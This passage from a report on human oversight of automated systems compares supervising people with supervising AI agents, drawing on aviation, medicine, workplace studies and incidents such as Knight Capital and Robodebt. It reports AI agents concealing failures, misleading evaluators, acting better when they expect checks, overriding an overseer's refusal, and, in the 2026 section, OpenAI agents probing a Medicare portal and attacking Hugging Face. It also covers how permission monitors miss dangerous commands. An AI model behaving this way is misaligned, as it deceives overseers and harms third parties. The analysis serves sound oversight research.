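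Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseers show signs of fatigue. A correlation could have other causes, though, since long, difficult tasks might affect both the reports and the overseers. A more convincing test would be to train two copies of an agent over several rounds, one on approvals from rested overseers and the other on approvals from tired ones. New reviewers would then look for planted faults in the work of both, without knowing which copy they were checking.

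### Which flaws more data can repair

A developer who finds a fault in a trained system may want to collect more ratings. Whether this helps depends on what was wrong with the original feedback.

| Flaw | Example for a refund system | Effect of more feedback of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Late | An audit finds wrong refunds after three months | The next fault can still run for three months |
| Sparse | Raters give one verdict on a case with 20 steps | Can reveal which steps mattered, if the verdicts are right and the cases varied |
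| Noisy | Raters sometimes misread an amount | Random errors largely cancel out |
| Systematically wrong | Raters trust any fluent explanation | The system learns the error more reliably |

Suppose raters score answers out of ten with random errors of about two points, and all of them overrate fluent answers by one point. The typical error for a fluent answer is 2.2 points with one rater, 1.4 when averaging four raters and 1.02 when averaging a hundred. Adding raters removes nearly all the random error but none of the shared error. If a hundred raters agree, the developer may also trust the score more than is justified.

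More data can help a reward model predict its raters' judgments more accurately, which should help with the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. It can't fix the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because when raters are misled, a model that predicts their judgments more accurately still reproduces their errors. To fix that, the developer needs raters with more time or skill, or a check that doesn't depend on the impression that misled them.

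Choosing what people rate can matter as much as the number of ratings. Lightman and colleagues estimated that feedback on the steps of a solution was about 2.6 times as efficient when they used their method to select solutions as when they chose them at random. They mostly selected wrong solutions that their current reward model gave high scores to, because the model learns the most from corrections to these. But they could find those solutions only because every maths problem came with a correct answer. A shop has no answer key for its refunds, so it is least likely to send a rater the mistakes that look convincing.

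## Supervising people compared with supervising machines

Before an online shop automates its refunds, an employee usually handles them. If her manager gives her the wrong rule, she may ask that same morning why a customer who paid $80 should get $100 back. The program that replaces her issues the refund without any warning to the manager. Supervisors learn much of what they know about employees' work from the employees themselves, often without asking. Studies of pilots, doctors, nurses, telephone callers and road builders give some idea of how useful this feedback is and how often people fail to speak up.

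### Norman's argument about missing feedback

In the 1980s, many people blamed "overautomation" for accidents in aircraft and industrial plants. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that automation usually did its normal work well but gave the people in charge too little feedback. When something happened that the automation couldn't handle, those people had to take over without knowing what it had been doing.

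His first example is a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying over the Pacific in 1985. The outermost right engine lost power, which would normally have turned the plane to the right. The autopilot countered this with the control wheel until it could do no more. The plane then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

In another of his examples, from 1987, an autopilot compensated for a fuel leak. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one tank when he saw the level in a different tank fall. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it to the captain, who sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel had moved to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the plane began to roll. By the time the second officer came back and reported a large leak, the plane was about 2,000 pounds out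 of balance.

In both planes, the crew could see the autopilot moving the wheel, which was a sign of the fault. Norman concluded that the crews had lacked someone to remark on it. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer who flies by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. But as the plane became harder to keep level, the first officer would probably say, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain would then know about the problem in time to deal with it.

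The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the official investigation of the first accident, complicates this because it shows that the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer told the captain that it had failed, and the first officer told him that the plane was losing speed. But the captain didn't know how much the autopilot was compensating for the uneven thrust. It had turned the wheel almost 23 degrees to the left by the time he disconnected it, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the thrust became uneven. For most of that time, the plane's heading had changed by only about four degrees. Then the plane began to bank. An instrument beside the airspeed indicator showed this, but the captain was watching the airspeed. He noticed the bank only when he disconnected the autopilot, at about the time the first officer warned him of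 it.

The crew talked to one another, but that didn't prevent the dive. Norman's imaginary first officer has an advantage over the real one because he is holding the controls and can feel the plane becoming harder to fly. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert if he had been flying by hand, which fits Bainbridge's warning about operators who only monitor. The most useful remark may have to come from whoever is doing the work, since nobody else can easily tell how difficult it has become.

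Norman had no experiment to support his prediction. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the original report. Norman planned to test the thought experiment formally, but the paper's evidence for his prediction comes from the cases.

He explains that the feedback is missing because the automation doesn't need it. A designer building a device to keep a plane level has finished once the plane stays level. Adding a warning for one known problem, such as a wheel that has moved too far, is easy, but it is much harder to design a system that can notice an unfamiliar problem or report it without irritating everyone. Designers had often given each instrument its own alarm, which produced too many alarms.

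Norman therefore described the automation of his day as having an intermediate level of intelligence. It could fly the plane, but it could not handle every fault or discuss faults when they occurred. He thought designers should make it either simpler or more intelligent. AI agents can now comment in ordinary language, which solves part of this problem, but they still have to recognise which of the many things they could mention matters.

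### When the crew stays silent

Another of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979, a small airliner approached Hyannis, on Cape Cod, too low and too fast. The first officer made nearly all the required calls, and the captain answered none of them. The captain may have been dead from a heart attack, but he often flew low and rarely answered calls anyway. He was also a senior executive of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The first officer didn't take over, and the plane crashed, leaving the captain dead and the first officer and six passengers seriously injured.

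The captain's usual behaviour had made his silence almost worthless as a sign that something was wrong. If a healthy captain answers 95% of calls, three unanswered calls in a row are 8,000 times as likely from an unconscious captain as from a healthy one, but only 1.4 times as likely if a healthy captain answers 10% of calls. Airlines require pilots to answer partly for this reason. A program that never reports any difficulty creates the same problem, because it is silent both during a fault and on a normal day.

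Norman also quotes the NTSB's summary of a United Airlines study in which captains in a simulator pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The aircraft hit the ground in 25% of cases. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were reluctant to take control. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft loses 350 feet in 30 seconds and 2,800 feet in four minutes, so the slowest crews could easily have hit the ground before they corrected the problem.

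Evidence from real flights is more reassuring. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher cite a survey in which almost a third of the pilots who responded had at some time been so incapacitated that a colleague had to take over, but this significantly threatened the safety of the flight in only 3% of cases. The Flight Safety Foundation (2005) describes an estimate of the risk from heart disease in pilots that assumed one accident for every 400 incapacitations. The United result is a hundred times worse, probably because a pilot who becomes violently ill is hard to overlook, while the captains in the simulator were acting out the hardest case to detect. People seem to be much better at replacing a colleague who has obviously failed than at recognising one whose failure is less obvious.

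People may be worst at supervising a colleague who is their boss. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) considered subtle incapacitation much more dangerous in a captain than in anyone else on the crew, because most captains constantly watch their subordinates. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including the one at Hyannis. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's error. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 such failures. In 53 of the 70, the error that went unchallenged was one the NTSB later counted as a cause of the accident.

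Procedural errors were much easier to challenge than bad tactical decisions. Crews let 11 of 73 procedural errors pass, but 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions. Most of those decisions were failures to act, such as continuing a landing that the captain should have abandoned. The NTSB suggests that a first officer may find it hard to decide when to object to inaction, and may wait in the hope that the captain will soon act. Unlike pointing out a forgotten switch, objecting to a decision can also look like a challenge to the captain's authority.

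These figures can't show how often crew members prevent accidents by speaking up, because a successful challenge leaves no accident to study. They do show that a second person may not give strong feedback, even with a duty to object and a strong personal interest in doing so. Rank should matter less to someone who oversees a machine, since contradicting a refund program doesn't put anyone's career at risk. But automation bias can have a similar effect, and timing is still a problem, because an overseer who watches an agent persist with a poor plan may also keep waiting for it to change course.

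### What a subordinate supplies without being asked

A good subordinate points out anything odd, asks about unclear instructions and refuses to do something clearly wrong. She also works at a pace her supervisor can follow and can face personal consequences if she causes harm. Current AI agents do some of these things, but few studies have measured how reliably.

Agents supply comments most readily, since many write a running account of their work. These accounts can be wrong, like the log of the failed pizza order in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They may also be longer than a person's. A clerk who has paid 80 refunds will mention the two that puzzled her, while an agent may describe all 80 in the same tone, leaving the overseer to find the puzzling ones.

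Questions can be even more useful, because they often reveal a fault before anyone acts on it. If a clerk asks whether "price" means the list price or the price on the receipt, her manager learns that the rule is ambiguous. Agents can ask such questions too, but many of their requests for permission come from a setting that requires approval for a type of action, so they don't show whether the agent has doubts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even the request to send the full invoice data looked routine. A clerk might have followed the same hidden instruction, but her manager would not have spent the day answering routine requests from her.

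An employee's refusal forces her manager to reconsider before any harm occurs. Developers also train AI models to refuse some requests. But someone trying to get a request past ten clerks has to persuade each of them, whereas wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Agents can also fail to respect an overseer's refusal, as one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* found.

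Two differences between supervising people and supervising machines, speed and personal liability, depend on the people who set up the system. An automated agent works too fast for its overseer to follow unless someone slows it down. It also has no salary or licence to lose, so the consequences of its mistakes fall on the company, the customer or the overseer. Personal liability gives an employee a reason to report a problem while it is small, though it can also give her a reason to hide it.

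A useful test would give agents and experienced employees the same tasks, some with planted faults, and count how often each reported the fault before acting. It would also have to count false alarms, because an agent that questioned every refund would score perfectly on the first measure, but its overseer would soon learn to ignore it.

Supervisors may also check people more carefully than they check machines. *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024) reviews research in which people expected other people to perform inconsistently and automation to be almost perfect. Distrust of a human partner can therefore lead to closer checking and better results. In Lee's own experiment, 132 people chose 13 of 20 patients for a clinic to treat and could then adopt a partner's choice instead. None did so when the partner had different goals.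 When the goals were similar, they adopted a human partner's choice more often than an automated one. The experiment did not test how well people catch faults. But if the research on expectations is right, when a shop replaces its clerk with a program, the manager may check the work less closely, in addition to no longer hearing the clerk's remarks.

### Whether people inside a process limit its harms

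*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay by McKernon and Shovelain for the research group Convergence Analysis, considers more broadly what society loses when machines replace people. It starts with harmful competition, such as countries cutting taxes to attract businesses until all of them collect less than they want. McKernon and Shovelain argue that such failures don't happen all the time because most systems are full of people who have some influence and some concern for those they deal with. Workers object to dangerous instructions, managers respond to the objections, and customers and voters put limits on both. If automation removes these people, or if they stop caring about one another, the worst outcomes should become more severe.

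They conclude that companies should be most careful about automating roles that connect many people. They are less worried about automating solitary work, such as entering data or maintaining machines, because doing so removes little human contact.

McKernon and Shovelain support their claim with examples rather than data, but field experiments on dishonesty at work partly test it. If concern for others limits harm, many people should behave well even when nobody checks. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor studied this at a company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations. Callers could earn more by recording pledges that nobody had made, and the company caught some of these by phoning the supposed donors. The researchers varied how much of this checking the callers could see.

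The study covered 768 employees, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. When checking seemed to decrease, some callers cheated much more, but many did not change their behaviour. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the difference in response between the opportunistic callers and the others at 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. Those who took advantage tended to think their employer was unfair or uncaring. This fits the essay quite well, since people's restraint depended on how they felt about their employer.

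Incentives can overcome that restraint. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another experiment with people who phoned donors, covering more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls. Workers whose pay depended on outperforming their colleagues got more done than those on a fixed wage, but they also cheated considerably and sabotaged one another. Competition led some of them to cause harm, which McKernon and Shovelain say people in the process should prevent.

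A larger experiment tested whether ordinary people would stop others from stealing if given more chances to intervene. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%. In others, organisers encouraged more residents to help monitor the project.

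The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. Greater participation by residents had little effect on average. *Monitoring Corruption* found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A plausible explanation is that a worker knows what the project owes him and loses money if an official keeps it, while the loss from a thin layer of gravel is spread across everyone who uses the road.

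Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the essay makes. People limit harm when they can see it, have the power to object, and either care about the victims or are the victims, but their presence alone is not enough. The number of connections in a role is also not a reliable guide to the danger of automating it. Keeping a plane level involves almost no human contact, but it was the automated task in two of Norman's cases, and the refund program's error could start with one person alone at a desk typing the wrong rule.

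McKernon and Shovelain credit empathy with effects that may come partly from the slowness of human work. People take time over each case, which delays harm and gives others a chance to notice it. A company could keep that protection in an automated process by limiting the number of actions per hour. It would be much harder to replace a worker who has met the person an instruction will hurt and objects for that reason.

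### What closer supervision achieves

If people fail to raise problems, a supervisor can try to get closer to the work. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American company with two office buildings several blocks apart. While the offices were open, engineers who worked in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more online comments on their code than engineers with teammates in the other building. The gap largely disappeared when everyone began working from home during the pandemic, which suggests that sitting together had caused most of it.

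Sitting near teammates increased even written feedback, which engineers could have sent from anywhere. But engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code, and senior engineers lost the most output because they gave much of the advice. The study measures how much feedback people received and how their careers developed, so it provides little evidence on whether serious faults became smaller. It suggests, though, that replacing junior engineers with agents could save senior engineers time but lose conversations in which people learn to recognise faults.

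*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) tested closer supervision in a hospital. Over nine months, 22 senior doctors alternated between two ways of supervising residents, who are qualified doctors still in training. They either joined the residents' daily rounds of patients already in the hospital or left the residents to do these rounds alone and call for help if needed.

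In the trial, there were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it, but chance could easily explain this reduction of about 15% (p = 0.21). Any benefit was too small for a study of this size to detect, which doesn't mean that closer supervision is useless. The most junior doctors also spoke less when a senior doctor was present, for 55 minutes per round instead of 64, so a supervisor who joins in to get better information may hear less from the people who know the patients best.

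Hospitals often ask a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that two checks were better than one. *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) suggests why, based on observations of nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital.

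The rules required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. The second nurse worked independently in only 36 cases. In 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated. Among doses that required a check, those that received a complete one were not clearly safer than those that did not. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

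Two reviewers can miss the same faults, as the models predicted. If one nurse misplaces a decimal point and reads out her answer, a second nurse checking it is likely to accept it. An overseer who reads an agent's explanation before looking at its work can accept the agent's mistakes in the same way.

Nurses also chose to make 416 checks that the rules did not require. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for unchecked doses for which a check was optional, and the errors were potentially less severe. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to be worried, or those who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful people. The study can't show which explanation is right because the checks weren't assigned at random.

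Even accurate feedback can make people perform worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from earlier studies. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile, but in more than a third of cases performance got worse. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. For example, a clerk can act on being told that the refund should match the price on the receipt, but being called the most careless person in the office would give her something to worry about instead.

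Tone doesn't affect a refund program, so a correct change to its rule has the same effect however rudely someone requests it. AI agents are less predictable because they respond to the wording of an instruction and may apply it too broadly or too narrowly. An overseer who corrects a person or an agent has to check what changed afterwards, since an accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better result.

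### Speed, copies and concealment

Some lessons from supervising people also apply to machines. A supervisor needs to know how hard the worker is finding the task, a second check has to be independent, and silence is informative only if the worker normally reports problems. But some differences between people and machines affect how large an unintended outcome can become.

People can change their behavior in anticipation of a review. In Olken's experiment, announcing the audits reduced theft from the start because officials expected an auditor. Late feedback can therefore reduce even the first loss if the people receiving it fear it. An ordinary program doesn't respond to the prospect of an audit. If the shop audits its refund program after three months, the audit can't prevent the overpayments made in that time, though it may help recover them. The success of audits on people may therefore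 not justify late reviews of machines, because machines may not be deterred.

The same delay does more harm when the work is done faster. Suppose a manager takes four minutes to recognise a problem, as the slowest crews did in the United study. A clerk who pays ten refunds an hour will not finish one in that time. A program working through a backlog at 10,000 an hour will pay 667, and if a quarter of them are $20 too high, the shop will lose about $3,300. When harm builds up over many actions, an employee's slower pace limits the loss without anyone having to plan for it. Slowness doesn't help when a single action can do all the damage, as in the crash at Hyannis.

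Copies of a program also share their faults. Suppose a shop has ten clerks, each with an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding a new refund rule. On average, one clerk gets it wrong. The chance that at least one does is 65%, but the chance that five or more do is only about one in 600. Now suppose the shop replaces the clerks with ten copies of one program, which has the same 10% chance of getting the rule wrong. The average is still one in ten, but there is a 90% chance that no copy has the fault and a 10% chance that they all do, in which case every refund follows the wrong rule.

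The copies cause fewer unintended outcomes, but each one is larger. These outcomes are also harder to detect, because identical copies agree with one another even when they are wrong, so the shop doesn't see the disagreement that would show that a clerk was wrong. Once the shop finds the fault in a program, though, it can correct every copy at once, whereas it would have to explain the rule to each clerk and hope they all remembered it. The difference is one of degree, because people can share faults too, for instance if all ten clerks learned from the same mistaken manual.

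One traditional reason to prefer machines is that people hide misconduct. The callers in Nagin's study cheated more when they thought there were fewer checks. In Olken's villages, officials who faced an audit stole less but gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, which would be harder for an auditor to object to. A simple refund program has no motive to hide its faults. If it overpays, it does so whether or not an auditor is watching, and an investigator can rerun it on last month's refunds to find out when the fault began.

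AI agents share some features with people and some with machines. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents concealed their failures, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can make a model better at misleading the people who evaluate it. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent's report is honest just because the agent has no job to lose. But an overseer can give the same awkward case to a thousand copies of an agent, tell half of them that someone will check the result, and compare the two groups, which no employer can do with a clerk. If the copies that expect a check behave better, announced audits will make the agent look safer than it is when unchecked.

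## Records from automated systems in use

Records from systems in use cover months or years of ordinary work with real money and customers, whereas experiments on oversight usually last about an hour and the participants know they are being studied. The records are harder to interpret because nobody planted the faults, so nobody knows how many went unnoticed. AI companies have published figures on how people supervise agents day to day, and investigators have reconstructed a few large failures in enough detail to show when the first signs appeared and how people responded.

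### How far agents run before a person steps in

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents, interviewed 20 development teams, and analysed 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Most of the systems had little freedom. Of the 60 whose developers reported how many steps the system took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five. Only 31 developers answered a question about how they evaluated their agents, and 74% of them said they relied on people to check the output.

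A step limit caps the number of actions an agent can take between reviews, but not the harm they can do, since an agent can delete a database in one step. Some teams therefore also restricted what their agents could change. One agent investigated faults in live software and wrote reports on them, but only engineers could make repairs.

Even when a person checks an agent's work immediately, the most informative feedback may come much later. One team built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. A reviewer could read its output within minutes, but the team found out whether the work was right only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Programmers can get informative feedback sooner because they can run tests on an agent's code right away.

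Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and warn against treating their percentages as typical of all agents. Developers also described their own systems, and those who supervise their agents badly may have been less willing to take part.

Usage logs avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million actions by agents that its customers had built. New users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

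Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more faults. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions were also unrelated to faults. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

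People were less involved in harder tasks. Among customers' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code made up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions give the overseer some of the feedback that a good employee would, though Anthropic cautions that they may be unnecessary or badly timed.

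Overall, 73% of actions by customers' agents appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared irreversible. These are rough estimates, because Claude itself classified the actions, and some may have been simulations. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers reviewed the results later in their own systems.

### What an approval rate reveals about attention

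For most of its history, Claude Code asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had chosen another setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a rate of 97% and suggested that many users were approving out of habit.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are harmful. One reviewer refuses exactly those 30, while another refuses 30 at random and stops about one harmful action. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a detection rate of 100% and the second about 3%.

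The approval rate is more useful if we know how many requests were harmful. If 100 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused 30 caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. Approvals could rise from 93% to 97% because reviewers have stopped reading the requests or because the agent makes fewer requests that should be refused.

Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of its requests to act. Users may well read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. They rarely have much to disagree with in a request to run a routine test.

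Approval rates also leave out users who have turned off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. If the most impatient users stop receiving requests, the approval rate among the remaining users could fall even as overall oversight weakens.

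Intervention counts are easier to interpret when an organisation also measures results. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they probably had less to correct. Without the success rate, the fall could also be explained by staff paying less attention.

Planting a dangerous request measures attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

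Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding human review would have reduced the misses only to 110. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore probably also harder for people to recognise.

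Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. If a faulty agent kept requesting the same dangerous action, a reviewer with a 17% chance of refusing each time would stop it after about six requests on average, and one with a 5% chance after about 20. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

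The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have done them little harm. People may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for many users, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests for confirmation don't keep people safe. But he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

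Anthropic's data from real sessions measure the size of the harm more directly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

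Auto mode missed more in an earlier test, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode could be worse than manual review for someone who checks every action carefully.

Someone who carefully reviews each action may still not be approving the overall result. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record of 47 approvals that does not show what the actions were leading to, though each may have looked reasonable when the user saw it. The refund clerk could likewise approve 47 correct payments without noticing that they were all going to one customer.

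### How much review a reliability target requires

Instead of asking for approval as often as people will tolerate it, an organisation could decide how reliable the results must be and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this with 750 clinical audits. In each one, an AI agent read a patient's records and answered a question, such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also stated how confident it was, and answers below a chosen level of confidence would go to a person. The reliability of the whole process is then

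reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate.

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% for one using GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for one using Claude Sonnet 5. To meet a reliability target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers but only 29.6% of the second's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong, so reviewers would spend less time on correct ones.

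For Sonnet 5, 70.4% of answers were accepted, and about 84% of those were right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the remaining 29.6% right, so overall reliability is about 86% (0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90). This is well above the target because the method requires a margin for statistical uncertainty.

The 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, because no reviewers took part. If reviewers succeeded 80% of the time, the share of answers needing review would rise from 29.6% to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and from 39.2% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Nine of the 16 agents in the study would need a person to review every answer, compared with one at 90%. Across all the targets that Chatrath and colleagues considered, the average share needing review would rise from 53.0% to 76.3%.

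Weak reviewers therefore create more work for themselves, and the extra work may make them even less accurate. By the same calculation, review cannot make the process more than 80% reliable if reviewers succeed 80% of the time and are more accurate than the agent even on the agent's highest-confidence answers. An organisation that relies on such a calculation should first measure its reviewers' success rate on its own work.

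### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, an error in its automated order system cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, describes how this happened.

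From 27 July, Knight installed new software on eight servers in stages. A technician forgot one of them, and no one checked the work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer, but Knight had moved the code that counted these shares in 2005 and never tested the function again.

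The first sign was a series of automatic emails that one of Knight's systems began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. The emails mentioned the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before trading began. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The information was early and accurate, but nobody acted on it.

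When the market opened at 9:30, the forgotten server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show it, and exceeding it didn't stop new orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. The screen fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures.

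Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. Because they misunderstood the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute of trading. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second, too soon for anyone watching a screen to respond. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

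### Four years of Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, went wrong much more slowly. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When it lacked more detailed information, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging a year's income across its fortnights could produce a debt the person didn't owe. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income for the second half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, and the government would demand some of the benefits back.

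The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, found that in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had questioned whether averaging was lawful. In 2016 the government automated much more of the process and left it largely to people to prove that they owed nothing. Many complained publicly. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

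The government didn't appeal this ruling or others like it, so no higher court tested the method at that point. It cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The refund clerk makes the same mistake when she reclaims one overpayment and leaves the rule unchanged. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from around 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

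Faster alarms would hardly have helped, since the government was warned before the scheme started. The government had also counted on the money in its budget, which may have made officials reluctant to question the method. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, people with the power and knowledge to stop the scheme may have lacked fitting intentions. To the extent that officials knew the debts were probably unlawful and carried on, it is doubtful that the harm was unintended.

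### Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026

On 18 June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. OpenAI learned of this in August, between six and eleven weeks later, and reported it to the government on 10 September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked a pause in training that September to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September.

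From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and took steps to contain them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At ten seconds per message or file, one person would have needed 194 hours to look through them, so nobody could have followed the exchange as it happened without software to pick out the important parts.

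OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a broader response in August, when the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. These measures could reduce the risk of another incident, but OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it had ended.

### Delay in noticing and delay in acting

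The table puts the four timelines together.

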